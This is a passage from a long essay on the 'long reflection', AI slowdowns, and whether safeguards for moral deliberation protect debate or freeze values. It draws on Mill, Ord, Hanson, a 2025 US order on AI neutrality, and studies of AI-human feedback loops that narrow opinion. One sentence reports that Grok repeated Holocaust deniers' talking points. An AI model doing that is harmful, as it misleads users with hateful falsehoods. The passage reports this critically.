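Ord anticipates part of this in his book. He accepts that protecting humanity's future means fixing a few constraints in place, and he prefers commitments that later generations could overturn, though only with great difficulty, as they can amend a constitution. He also warns that a world state might lock in bad values, and guesses that a minimal set of binding international rules would be enough. MichaelA adds that by the time humanity reached the long reflection, it would probably have learned how to restrain reckless actors. That may be right, but a society that restrains people well can still fail to notice when it should stop. In his notes, Ord also suggests requiring a large supermajority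 for choices that close off many others. If people must keep waiting until a supermajority agrees to act, Hanson's fourth step follows directly.

### Ideas that nothing tests

A society could reason badly even without a world government. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks 2022) is a red-team exercise, a deliberate attempt to find how a plan might fail. Larks assumes that the long reflection would be hostile to economic growth. Ord and MacAskill didn't ask for that, but Larks thinks future generations could easily read their proposal that way.

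Some ideas spread because they help people understand the world. Others spread because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good, help a group claim resources, or come with penalties for doubters. War, hunger and trade discourage at least some false beliefs. A tribe that misunderstands its prey goes hungry, and a firm that misreads its customers loses money. Larks expects that without such pressures, catchiness and social pressure would determine which ideas spread. A fixed economy would make this worse, because one group could then gain only at another's expense, and moral appeals are useful in that competition. Propagandists start from the conclusion that they deserve more and then look for premises to support it.

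Larks's main example is the modern university. Larks argues that "woke" ideas took firmer hold there than in business because academics depend on their peers for jobs and publication, whereas a firm that puts belief before competence loses money. Larks gives no measurements. Anyone who thinks the ideas were right will instead conclude that academics noticed something that firms had no financial reason to notice.

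MacAskill would replace competition with a system in which different societies try different ways of living, people move to the ones they prefer, and strong norms discourage lying and brainwashing. Larks answers that outright lies do less damage to universities than subtler faults, such as rerunning an analysis until it gives the result the researcher wants. Migration can also mislead, because a society that raises no children may be slightly more pleasant to live in and so attract immigrants, even though it depends on the societies that raised them. MacAskill has also suggested international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Once the most attractive country reached its limit, people could no longer show that they preferred it by moving there.

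Lukas Gloor, commenting under the post, adds that comfort could change what people care about. Dedicated altruists often get their sense of mission from something like desperation about the state of the world. If others had already dealt with poverty and factory farms, moral reflection might feel more like writing the novel one had always meant to write. Gloor considers this neither good nor bad in itself. He is also undecided about competition. Without it, people might reflect more carefully, or they might drift into extreme values that they could never live by under everyday pressures.

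His point applies to the long reflection that MacAskill describes in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill*, which would take place after scarcity has ended and without today's urgent problems. It barely applies to an AI slowdown that began now, because campaigners would still have all their current urgent causes. But if Williams is right, a society in the long reflection that believed it had solved its urgent problems would probably still be committing some great wrong, and fewer people would be inclined to look for it.

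### Practical success and moral insight

Larks's argument relies on a link between getting practical things right and getting moral things right, but the link is weak in places. Hunger leads a tribe to correct its mistaken beliefs about deer, but not its belief that it may enslave its neighbours, since a tribe that enslaves them may well eat better. Fish farming is profitable every year, but its profits are evidence about the price of fish, not about whether the fish suffer.

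Hanson's later essay *Our Big Oops* makes this difficulty clearer, perhaps unintentionally. He argues that war, famine and disease once weeded out peasant cultures that had drifted into harmful customs, and their neighbours replaced them. Peace, wealth and a single worldwide elite culture have weakened this selection, so he expects customs to drift until they undermine the societies that hold them, most plausibly through low fertility. Yet he thinks weaker selection has plausibly also brought more democracy and leisure, and less war and dominance. Most people would call several of those changes moral progress. Hanson answers that lineages with maladaptive customs disappear, whatever else they valued. That is a good reason to want a decent society to survive, but the fact that a society has survived is still poor evidence that it is decent.

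History supports Larks somewhat better. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his book, describes a clear decline in persecution over the centuries and a rise in personal freedom and political equality. He expects growing knowledge, coordination and abundance to allow further progress. But he also says that people recognized the plight of animals only after twentieth-century industry had severely harmed them. Growth may have helped people become more tolerant, but it also led to factory farming.

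Two parts of Larks's argument hold up better. Many moral questions depend on facts, such as whether fish feel pain or how people fare when others run their lives for them, and a society that stopped investigating the world would get these wrong more often. Engineering and science also train people to follow a chain of reasoning and admit error, which is useful in ethics. Both points favour continued research over an enforced halt, though neither requires war or rapid growth.

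Ord and Larks also disagree about whether people think better when something depends on the result. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord called current political discourse very poor and set a much higher standard for the long reflection, a consensus that people might still accept in a thousand years. He hoped that much of the thinking could happen in a quiet period, before anyone realised that the conclusions could take effect and started fighting over them. Larks sees that quiet as the problem, because nobody would face consequences for mistakes. Courts combine elements of both. A judge has a secure salary and gains nothing from the verdict, but she must hear evidence from each side, and a higher court can overturn her. Moral inquiry could work in a similar way, with little money or status depending on the answer and plenty of critics free to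 attack it.

### Flawed people and narrower tools

Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, posted in July, objects to the long reflection from the opposite direction. He believes that people are bad at thinking, not simply short of time for it, as the name suggests. In his view, they have no workable moral theory, plan poorly over long periods and overrate their own competence at both philosophy and strategy. They also treat morality as a status game, and flattery or a plausible-sounding philosophy can easily mislead them. He chose flaws that he thinks will be hard to fix even with help from AI. He therefore wants a long process of self-correction before anyone builds superintelligence, and admits that it may fail.

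Dai shares Larks's worry about status contests but draws the opposite conclusion. Larks expects growth and competition to limit these contests, but the people on whom Dai bases his list already live with plenty of both. Dai's evidence suggests only that growth and competition don't eliminate the problem, so a static society might still be worse.

He hopes that humans have "mysteriously" made progress on these flaws over a very long time and may continue if nobody gains the power to derail them. One commenter finds the progress less mysterious, because technology has made it easier to treat people decently. A nobleman in 1526 had more use for slaves than a rich household in 2026, which can pay for help with its chores. If that is right, a general halt to technological development would slow moral progress even if people kept reasoning as well as before.

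Ord, replying to Dai in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, says he never proposed such a halt. He says he meant that people should delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until they could be sure that the risk was low or unavoidable. Meanwhile, they would develop many narrower and safer tools, in the spirit of Wikipedia and theorem provers. He accuses Hanson of attacking a straw man, a ban on all new technology. He also regards Dai's proposal as part of the long reflection, not a rival to it, because improving people's ability to think was always going to be necessary.

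The reply answers much of the stagnation argument, since growth, science and commerce would continue. It answers Hanson less completely. His argument starts from ordinary choices that nobody regards as radical. Ord's version lets those choices accumulate, so it protects people from a few sudden, irreversible changes but not from gradual ones. That retreat is sensible, but it gives up some of what a long reflection seemed to offer. Ord also believes that MacAskill, like him, always had a period before superintelligence in mind, but MacAskill's 2018 references to "vast intelligence" and to AIs doing moral philosophy are hard to reconcile with a period in which AIs are tools like theorem provers.

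Narrowing the delay to fewer technologies does not shorten it either. Ord still thinks thousands of years would be ideal, and over that time people could become as attached to a ban on one technology as to a ban on many. Enforcement would probably also grow more intrusive, because every improvement in computers and in the permitted tools would let more people build the forbidden system.

### No agreed way to end

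Ord's other safeguard is to avoid formality. He argues that philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over three thousand years with no master plan, and that trying to formalise the process could leave people stuck in a trap. He expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. An informal process has no voting rule for a small group to exploit, but it also has no recognised end and nobody with the authority to declare one. *Reading List Preview* asks how people could know that the reflection was complete.

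Dai begins his essay by asking what an AI pause is for and when it would end. One commenter replied that it is reasonable to pause to gain time without settling what comes next, and Dai largely accepted this. The question of when to end a pause is harder for his own proposal. When a reader asked how anyone would know that humans had become safe, another suggested a mathematical model of social stability, which may or may not be possible. The next commenter took the answer to be "never" and called that a non-starter.

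Dai also fears that collective overconfidence will lead people to end the delay too early. A demanding rule for ending it would guard against that but give Hanson's small group its veto, while a lax rule would do the reverse. No threshold avoids both dangers, so whoever designs a slowdown has to decide which is worse, and the answer may change as the delay goes on.

A slowdown measured in years avoids most of the damage that Hanson and Larks predict, but only if it ends. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* doesn't specify how much scientific agreement or public support would lift its ban, or who would judge whether there was enough. Unless the Sanders–Casar bill gave its pause an expiry date, officials could prolong it without a vote by not finishing the safety rules.

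## The reply that safeguards can protect deliberation without protecting its conclusions

An expiry date helps keep a safeguard from outlasting its purpose. It is also part of a more general reply to the critics, which is that a rule can protect the way people argue about fish farming without protecting fish farming. Defenders can give this reply without believing that present society is nearly free of serious wrongs. They can accept everything Williams says about unrecognised catastrophes and conclude that the means of discovering them deserve protection.

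### Mill on the right to feel sure

John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of the argument in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). If a government suppresses a true opinion, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. If it suppresses a false one, they lose the clearer understanding they would have gained by answering it, and their own true belief becomes a "dead dogma" that they can repeat but not defend. This second loss occurs even when the authorities are right, and it is much like the harm in moral deference.

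Mill argues that people may act on a belief when its critics have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed. The beliefs with the best warrant, he writes, rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded", and even Newton's physics would deserve less trust if the law forbade anyone to question it. This is his reply to the objection that governments may ban opinions they sincerely think dangerous, since they also levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement and nobody concludes that they should do neither. A government that forbids people to refute its belief destroys the reason for confidence in it.

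On this view, a country may keep farming fish while it debates whether to stop, but it must not shut down the debate and then treat the practice as justified.

Mill's most striking example is Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the gentlest of rulers. Marcus thought it his duty to persecute Christians because he believed the old religion held society together. Like Williams, Mill concludes that sincerity doesn't protect people from grave error, and he adds that wisdom doesn't either. He also rejects the claim that a belief is too useful to question, since people can be as wrong about what is useful as about what is true. A government that cites social cohesion to restrict what AI may argue relies on the same kind of claim.

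Mill's argument counts against safeguards that hide AI-written arguments from the people deliberating. He thinks that silencing an opinion mainly wrongs those who would have heard it, so it makes little difference that an AI system has no right to speak. If the organisers of the food assembly withhold the case against fish farming, its members lose the chance to consider it, even if an AI wrote it. But a member who simply adopts the AI's conclusion also holds what Mill calls a dead dogma. That gives the organisers a good reason to make members work through the argument, but no reason to hide it.

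He also believed that social penalties silenced more people in England than the law did, because the threat of losing a livelihood could deter someone from speaking as much as the threat of prison. An AI system has no livelihood to lose, so it could raise objections that a cautious employee would keep to herself. But the company that sells the system decides how it behaves, and might lose customers over those objections.

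### The lock-in paradox

Someone has to keep Mill's invitation open, and MacAskill explains why in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, in passages that Hanson quotes in his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). MacAskill argues that if nobody interfered, cultural evolution would determine which values prevailed, and it would tend to favor ideologies that produce military power and try to eliminate their rivals. Preventing value lock-in may therefore require locking in some institutions and ideas, such as free speech and room for political experiment. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox.

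A Happier World, a video channel that adapted the book, illustrates the danger with ancient China. Confucians, Legalists and Mohists (who thought people should care about others as much as themselves) competed for influence until the Qin, who favoured Legalism, conquered the country in 221 BC and suppressed the competing schools. After the Qin dynasty fell 15 years later, Confucianism became the favoured doctrine, and successive dynasties embraced it until 1912. In this account, conquest ended the competition before argument could settle it, and nobody had built an institution that could survive the conquest.

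The paradox is less troubling than its name suggests, because an institution can resist some causes of change and not others. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on how advanced AI could make institutions extremely durable, gives the example of an institution whose values depend only on certain people's decisions. A constitution that can be changed by votes but not by coups is stable in roughly this way. Defenders of safeguards want rules that prevent change through force, fraud or monopoly but allow it in response to a good argument. The same report describes the reverse arrangement, which an institution's managers could also call a safeguard, in which the institution keeps its AI systems away from any reasoning that might change their values and, at the extreme, halts progress in philosophy.

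Hanson thinks MacAskill treats two different processes as one. In the first, an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the second, nobody takes over, but competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common. Hanson doubts that immortality alone would produce the first outcome, since firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and their values still change. MacAskill's remedies mostly target competition and call for bodies strong enough to limit it and to stop change for a while. Hanson objects that those bodies could become the power that takes over. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such regulators than under open competition. He also suspects that many people want regulation because they are sure they already know the best values, though he does not include MacAskill among them.

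His objection is strong against anything that requires a world authority, such as a limit on a country's population. It has little force against a judge's instructions to a jury or a city's decision to buy from several AI companies, since neither creates a body that could dominate anyone, and other cities can do things differently. An international slowdown falls in between, because inspectors would need real power over other people's computers.

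In the same review, Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values. If he is right, safeguards for deliberation protect something less important than their defenders suppose. But the critics' objection is also weaker, because an AI argument kept out of a debate would probably have changed little.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser makes a more political complaint in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023). He grants that MacAskill wants to preserve a "plurality of values", but says this is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which would mean tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious people as well as open-minded and exploratory ones. He writes that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as legislators for humanity without anyone's consent, and he expects resentment and resistance. Schliesser's practical point, that people who live under a safeguard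 they never agreed to need some way to contest it, holds whether or not any process can be fair without taking moral sides.

### Four questions

The difference between protecting a process and protecting a conclusion is easier to apply as a set of questions about a particular rule:

1. Does it restrict arguments by their conclusion?
2. Can those it harms challenge it?
3. Does it expire or face review?
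4. Could a successful argument still change law and practice?

The question of whether a rule protects a conclusion comes more or less directly from Mill. One way to answer it is to ask whether officials would treat an argument the same way if it supported the opposite conclusion. If they wouldn't, the rule protects a conclusion, no matter how the rule is worded.

Challenges to a rule are harder to arrange when some of those it harms, such as fish and people not yet born, cannot object themselves, so other people need standing to object for them. Expiry dates and reviews address the fear that a temporary restriction will become permanent through habit or neglect.

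The last question is meant to identify safeguards that leave debate free but powerless. Under the Corwin Amendment, Americans could have kept condemning slavery freely, but Congress would have had no power to abolish it. This question probably matters most, because a rule that does badly on the other three can still be repealed if argument can change the law, including the rule itself.

### Many voices or none

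The first example is a pluralism requirement that meets all four tests. A city that uses AI to prepare its citizens' assemblies buys several systems from separate companies and lets each argue for views that few people hold. The rule doesn't mention any particular view. Residents can complain that the briefing has left a view out, the city reopens the contracts every three years, and the council must reply to whatever the assembly recommends.

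The city could go further and give one AI system the standing job of arguing against current practice, whatever that is. The system would argue against fish farming today, and if the country banned fish farms, it would argue against the ban. As Mill points out, even the Catholic Church hears a "devil's advocate" before it declares anyone a saint.

A neutrality rule might forbid AI systems to make any moral argument. As worded, it treats both sides alike, so it passes the test about conclusions. But fish farming can continue without anyone making a moral argument for it, so the rule would mostly restrain people who wanted a change. A briefing with the ethics removed would still cover tonnage, jobs and prices, and a reader would reasonably assume that nothing else was at stake.

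The nearest real case is narrower. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires factual accuracy and open acknowledgement of uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

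That exception makes part of the order resemble a disclosure rule. A company can comply by revealing, for example, the standing instructions it gives its model. A federal official who asked for the case against fish farming could still get it. Such disclosure protects deliberation because readers can allow for a slant they know about.

But the only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it calls destructive. It includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism in DEI. People who think a present practice is unjust often rely on those concepts, and the claims involved are partly factual and can be tested. To that extent, the order restricts arguments by their conclusion. It did not need to do this. For example, one of the abuses it cites is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which a simple requirement of historical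 accuracy would have covered.

The means of challenge are weak. The order gives nobody a right that a court could enforce. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office's memo on how agencies should comply, requires agencies to let staff report answers that violate either principle. An official could complain under the truth-seeking principle if they thought a model had left out a fact, but would have no obvious ground for complaint if they thought it had left out a serious moral objection.

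Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, adds that complaints usually go to the vendor and that vendors evaluate their own models. She also accuses the administration of enforcing neutrality unevenly. Her organisation and others had warned the budget office that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points, yet agencies kept expanding its use. Hickok campaigns on these questions, but evidence could settle the accusation. The memo includes a suitable test, which is a form of the reversal test. Agencies may, but don't have to, ask vendors how their models respond to paired prompts on political topics.

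The order has no expiry date. OMB's memo expires in December 2027, two years after its issue, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. That is better than having no expiry date, but it lets one appointed official extend the policy without a vote.

The order is still in force, and agencies are applying it differently. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May for its own purchases. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, softened its contract terms after companies objected. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the new clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the language against partisan judgements, and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make their models answer factually. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language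 of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, it will later go through formal rulemaking, which will give the public another chance to comment. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a stricter Pentagon memo, dated 20 October, that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies template contract language for enforcing them.

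Even the softened clause lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and, as Will notes, suspend its use at any time. The paper on fish farming was itself unsolicited. An exception for judgements that users request protects objections people already know about but does little for those nobody has thought of, which Williams most wants societies to find. Under the order, a vendor whose contract ends for non-compliance also pays the cost of removing its system, which GSA now caps at 25 per cent of the affected order. This gives vendors good reason to train their models not to volunteer such judgements, much as Mill's heretic had reason to keep quiet when he needed his job.

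The order's scope limits the damage, because the order applies to federal purchases and its text expresses reluctance to regulate AI in the private market. An official who gets a bland answer at work can ask another model the same question at home, and a campaigner, a newspaper or a member of Congress can use any model they like. A successful argument could still change the law, but that protection would become much weaker if Congress extended the same rule to every chatbot in the country.

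### Slowdowns that end and slowdowns that drift

A slowdown restricts AI regardless of which conclusions it might later support, so almost any form of slowdown passes the test about conclusions. People can also keep using existing AI systems to develop arguments throughout. A country could ban fish farming in the third year of a slowdown because of arguments that an older model had helped to write.

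A well-built slowdown differs from an open-ended one mainly in what happens when people can't agree. Suppose a slowdown lapses every two years unless the legislature renews it, and the chance of renewal is 80 per cent each time. It will last ten years on average. If it instead continues until the legislature repeals it, and the chance of repeal in any two-year period is 5 per cent, it will last 40 years on average. Public opinion could be identical in the two cases, because divided legislatures often fail to pass anything, and that failure ends a slowdown that has an expiry date but prolongs one that doesn't.

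An expiry date reverses the veto that worries Hanson, because a small group may be able to block an extension of the delay. That is a drawback for anyone who thinks, as Dai does, that overconfident people will want to stop too early. A sensible design would combine the date with published safety tests. Developers who passed the tests could end the slowdown early, and if nobody had passed by the expiry date, legislators would have to vote in public on whether to extend it.

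Renewal votes also give people harmed by the delay a regular chance to object. A patient waiting for a treatment could testify, and so could an animal charity that expected more capable AI to strengthen its case. Under an open-ended slowdown, they could still petition for repeal, but nobody would have to schedule a hearing.

Critics of an open-ended slowdown would also have to show that a system was safe when the law prevented anyone from building it. They would be free to argue against the restriction, but the evidence needed to end it might come only from the activity it forbids. A slowdown could avoid this problem by licensing small, supervised experiments, though these would carry some risk. Ord's version of the long reflection, with its narrower tools, leaves more room for gathering such evidence than a general halt would.

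### Where the room should be empty of AI

Juries already combine openness with seclusion. Jurors in a criminal trial listen to lawyers and witnesses who are trying to influence them, then retire and decide among themselves. An AI-free zone could follow the same order. The food assembly would receive the paper on fish farming, labeled as written by an AI system. Fish farmers would reply, members would question both sides, and then the members would deliberate among themselves, without AI.

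A total ban is worded as neutrally as the neutrality rule and has the same bias towards current practice. But it is simple to enforce, and it spares members the temptation to defer to a fluent machine. It also avoids a selection problem. An AI system can produce 500 arguments in a morning, and whoever chooses the five that members hear gains a new way to steer them. If the organisers choose, they may leave out the embarrassing ones. A fairer rule might let each member and each interested group submit one AI-written argument, with the same page limit for all.

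In *The AI Bargain*, Graeff (2026) supports something close to the open version. He worries about what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling", in which people lose the ability to deliberate as they rely on machines, much as drivers with satellite navigation forget how to read a map. He calls for more face-to-face forums, in addition to existing juries, classrooms and community meetings. But he would allow AI recommendations in public decisions as starting points for discussion, and he cites projects in Taiwan and in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where AI helped more people take part.

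The DemocracyNext paper offers a way to decide which uses of AI belong in deliberation. Chwalisz and colleagues borrow the complexity scientist David Krakauer's distinction between tools that compete with a human capacity and tools that complement it. A tool competes with a capacity if the capacity fades once the tool is taken away. People who have trained on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, so the abacus is complementary.

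Their clearest example of replacement is an AI agent that deliberates in a participant's place. The participant never has to explain her view, hear objections to it or change her mind. Their example of strengthening is Cartographer, an app that assemblies in Japan have used. After an expert has spoken and taken questions, each member spends time alone with the app, which prompts her to set out what she thinks and what she doesn't yet understand. Each table then looks at its members' answers together on a large screen before the conversation starts. Members have therefore examined their own positions before they talk, and the most confident speaker has less chance to frame the discussion.

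Shutaro Aoyama, one of Cartographer's developers, warns that the order of its questions and the wording of its summaries can shape what users think. He calls the worst outcome "ventriloquism with good UX", in which software produces a coherent opinion and presents it to the user as her own. An app like this could favour a conclusion without anybody intending it, so the reversal test ought to cover its prompts as well as its rules.

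The distinction suggests an AI-free zone much narrower than a ban on the whole proceeding. Chwalisz and colleagues think that automatic transcription and translation take almost nothing away from participants, because taking minutes doesn't make people better citizens. An AI-written first draft of a summary does some of the members' work for them, but they can take it apart and revise it. Having AI make sense of the discussion for them defeats the purpose of meeting. A zone based on this reasoning would keep AI out when members weigh the arguments and reach a judgement, and allow it for much of the rest.

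The paper about fish falls on both sides of the distinction, because it raises a perspective the group had missed and also supplies a ready-made conclusion. Chwalisz and colleagues recognise a very similar hard case, in which a tool leads to a better recommendation and participants understand why it is better but could not have produced it themselves. They say there is no single answer about when to accept this trade-off. On Mill's account, the members' understanding would matter a great deal, because it separates a living belief from a dead one.

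The paper's central claim is that decisions are more trustworthy and legitimate when the process exercises people's ability to deliberate, and it calls this a hypothesis. Krakauer's test is empirical, but researchers have not applied it to most of these tools, so the paper reasons about which kind each is likely to be. Future work would need to develop measures and follow participants over time. The nearest evidence the paper cites is about individuals. In a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, people who had used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse when they lost access to it. That makes the worry reasonable, but short individual tasks are very different from four weekends of argument about food policy. Until someone compares assemblies that use the two kinds of tool, organisers should treat the list of approved uses as provisional and set a date for revising it.

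### The delay that remains

Even a safeguard that does well on all four questions will delay or exclude some good arguments. A jury that must hear both sides takes longer to convince. Page limits exclude some sound points along with the bad ones. A two-year slowdown postpones whatever a better system would have helped people notice, and no hearing can identify in advance who would have benefited.

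Mill took this kind of loss seriously. He denied that truth always defeats persecution, and wrote that it may be "thrown back for centuries". By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and authorities put it down each time. He thought truth's advantage was that people tend to rediscover it, until one of its reappearances comes at a favourable moment. The safeguards discussed here don't imprison anyone, and a well-built one leaves many more ways for an argument to return, but people still have to wait until it does.

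Well-designed safeguards can shorten the wait considerably. Suppose a country holds one food assembly a year, and each has a 10 per cent chance that a member will think of the case against fish farming unaided. Under a total ban on AI arguments, the case will first come up, on average, in the tenth assembly, nine years after the first. If AI may contribute but experts must spend a year checking its factual claims, the case will come up in the second assembly, after one year instead of nine. If the argument is sound, that year of delay is still bad for the farmed fish.

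Defenders can fairly say that the same year gives people time to find the flaw in an unsound argument, and that nobody knows beforehand whether an argument is sound. The value of the wait depends on how often checkers find a problem, which organisers could record. If the checks hardly ever changed a claim over several years, the case for a shorter wait would be strong. An assembly might also keep a fast track for arguments that allege very serious harm, but somebody would have to decide which allegations qualified without first deciding whether they were true.

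## The counter-charge that unguarded AI would freeze values itself

Some defenders of safeguards think that leaving AI unguarded could itself hold back moral progress. AI systems learn their values from what people already think, and then advise enormous numbers of them. If that advice makes people hold more firmly to the views they started with, unguarded AI would preserve present prejudices. Critics who call a safeguard a delay are assuming instead that, without it, people would keep revising their moral views and AI would only supply more good arguments.

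### Old norms or new ones

Kenward and Sinclair (2021) pose an early version of this worry as a dilemma in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*. Anyone who builds a machine that makes moral decisions, or advises on them, has to choose its values, and widely shared principles settle too few cases. For example, no agreed account of human rights determines whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian. Companies also want customers to trust their machines, and people tend to trust machines whose moral judgments match their own. Kenward and Sinclair therefore expect most companies to build in prevailing norms.

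Such machines could entrench those norms in several ways. One is moral deskilling, which also worries Graeff. Formal rules are also hard to remove once other rules depend on them, which is why English employment law still contains remnants of the law of "master and servant". Advice can soothe a conscience too. Someone uneasy about farmed fish might hear from an assistant that a certified farm is a responsible choice, and give the matter no more thought. Reformers have usually won by persuading a majority through argument, example and sacrifice, and they have less chance to influence decisions that people leave to a machine.

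Kenward and Sinclair also object to the obvious remedy of building in better values than the prevailing ones. An engineer who picks one progressive morality from the many available imposes a personal choice and, unlike one who encodes the consensus, cannot claim to reflect the public. People also resent anyone who seems to claim moral superiority, and they discount outsiders' views. An argument from a distrusted outsider can even strengthen the opinion it attacks. A machine is an extreme outsider, and it cannot set an example or make a sacrifice. It can only give reasons, which Kenward and Sinclair rank among the least effective means of persuasion.

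Later evidence weakens the psychological part of this objection. Kenward and Sinclair knew of no study that had tested how people react to moralising machines, but *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites later trials in which language models were at least as persuasive as people. The problem of legitimacy remains, and persuasive machines make it worse because a company's choice of values then has more effect.

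Giving machines good values might also backfire economically. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose between an AI agent that can only cooperate and one that can also cheat. Some are selfish, and others like to cooperate if the other side does. When the cooperative people are too scarce to count on meeting one another, everyone cheats. An agent that visibly cannot cheat solves this problem, because cooperative people can see that it is safe to cooperate with it. But selfish people can also see that it cannot cheat, and they exploit its owner. They earn more, and the model assumes that types who earn more become more common. The cooperative share of the population therefore shrinks until nobody wants the agent that cannot cheat.

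Ao and Wu have no data on real populations, and their result depends on the rules of the game. If people are allowed to refuse to deal with anyone whose agent can cheat, one possible outcome is that everyone uses the honest agent and selfish people gain nothing. The effect of a machine's values on people's values therefore depends partly on the institutions around it.

### People and machines that confirm each other

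*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how entrenchment could happen without anyone choosing it. Models learn from people, repeat what they have learned, and then learn again from the people they have influenced. The problem is that the same opinions get counted twice. Suppose a thousand users each lean slightly towards the view that fish feel no pain, and a model trained on their messages gives each of them the answer that fish probably feel none. Each user takes this for an independent opinion and becomes more confident, although the answer is partly based on her own messages. The next model then learns from these more confident users.

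In the mathematical version, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone receives new but imperfect evidence at each step, and each person also hears the AI's summary of what the group believes. Let n be the number of people, r the weight the AI gives to each person's report, and s the weight each person gives to the AI's summary. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equal to one's own. If the product nrs is at most 1, everybody converges on the truth. If it is more than 1, the group converges on a false value with growing confidence, and the new evidence never corrects it.

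With 100 people, this happens if r and s each exceed just 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that people probably trust each source less as the group grows, so having a huge number of users does not guarantee this outcome.

The same formula offers some support for a pluralism requirement. If the 100 people divide equally among four AIs that don't learn from one another, r and s must exceed 0.2 before any group goes wrong. Groups that did go wrong would also tend to settle on different errors, and the disagreement would give people a reason to check. Both benefits shrink if companies train their models on each other's output. Giving everyone a personal AI would not solve the problem, since in Qiu and colleagues' view it replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones.

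They also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for the young. In each round, they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which was given only a summary of their views. On one question, about the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, they clustered tightly around 0.9. Opinions on all four questions ended near 0.9 or 0.1, and the pattern held across eight runs.

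The set-up made agreement likely. The researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, gave them no new evidence, and had one model play every part. Real users also have friends, newspapers and experiences of their own. Still, the groups ended near the extremes, which is notable because one might have expected a summary of two camps to pull them towards the middle.

### Fewer ideas in real conversations

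Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts, arranged them in a tree by similarity, and picked out the 2.5 per cent most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity ranges from 0, when the concepts in a set are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. They reasoned that if the loop is real, the diversity of users' messages should turn downwards when the site switches to a newer GPT version, which has learned from more recent human data.

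On the main measure, it did so at all three switches they could examine, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4. Other measures gave less consistent results for the last GPT-3.5 switch. Over the whole year, moral and political diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5.

The researchers also followed the heaviest 1 per cent of users and controlled for language, date, length of conversation and other differences. All six measures fell with each update, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Those two were small, at about 0.1 points per update, or roughly a seventh of the standard deviation of the variation that the analysis did not explain. The fall in the main measure was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

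A drop at a version switch is consistent with the feedback loop but doesn't prove it. A new version may prompt different follow-up questions simply because it answers in a different style, regardless of what it has learned from users. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occur, and suggest that AI companies run randomised trials on their own chatbots.

Even if the loop did cause the drops, a loss of diversity doesn't show that people are locked into a false belief. The measure tracks which subjects people mention, not which side they take. A thousand people arguing bitterly about abortion would score lower for diversity than a thousand people who agreed with each other about abortion, taxes and prayer. People can also converge because an argument was good, as most have on slavery. A belief is locked in if it survives contrary evidence, and researchers can't tell whether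 it does from a year of chat logs. They would have to give people good evidence against a shared belief and see whether heavy users of AI change their minds less readily than others.

This comparison will get harder over time. Companies can keep AI-written text out of their training data, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that this does not bring back people whose thinking AI has never influenced. AI-free zones could help a little. New York's one-year classroom ban lets researchers compare pupils there with pupils elsewhere, though many of the New York pupils will still use AI at home.

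Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think that whether AI makes people's views more alike depends on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how many people take the advice and how closely they follow it. AI could even widen the range of opinion by giving people information they would not otherwise have found. They concede that nobody yet knows how often people let AI make up their minds for them, because most studies measure intentions or general use.

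### Assistants that remember who people were

An AI could slow moral change without spreading any falsehood. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a July paper from Google DeepMind, study personal assistants that learn what their users value but always learn it a little late. Their model has three main quantities:

- V is what the user values now.
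- M is the assistant's picture of V, built up from past interactions.
- E is the social optimum, the set of values that would serve the user best in her present surroundings. It moves as technology, the economy and customs change.

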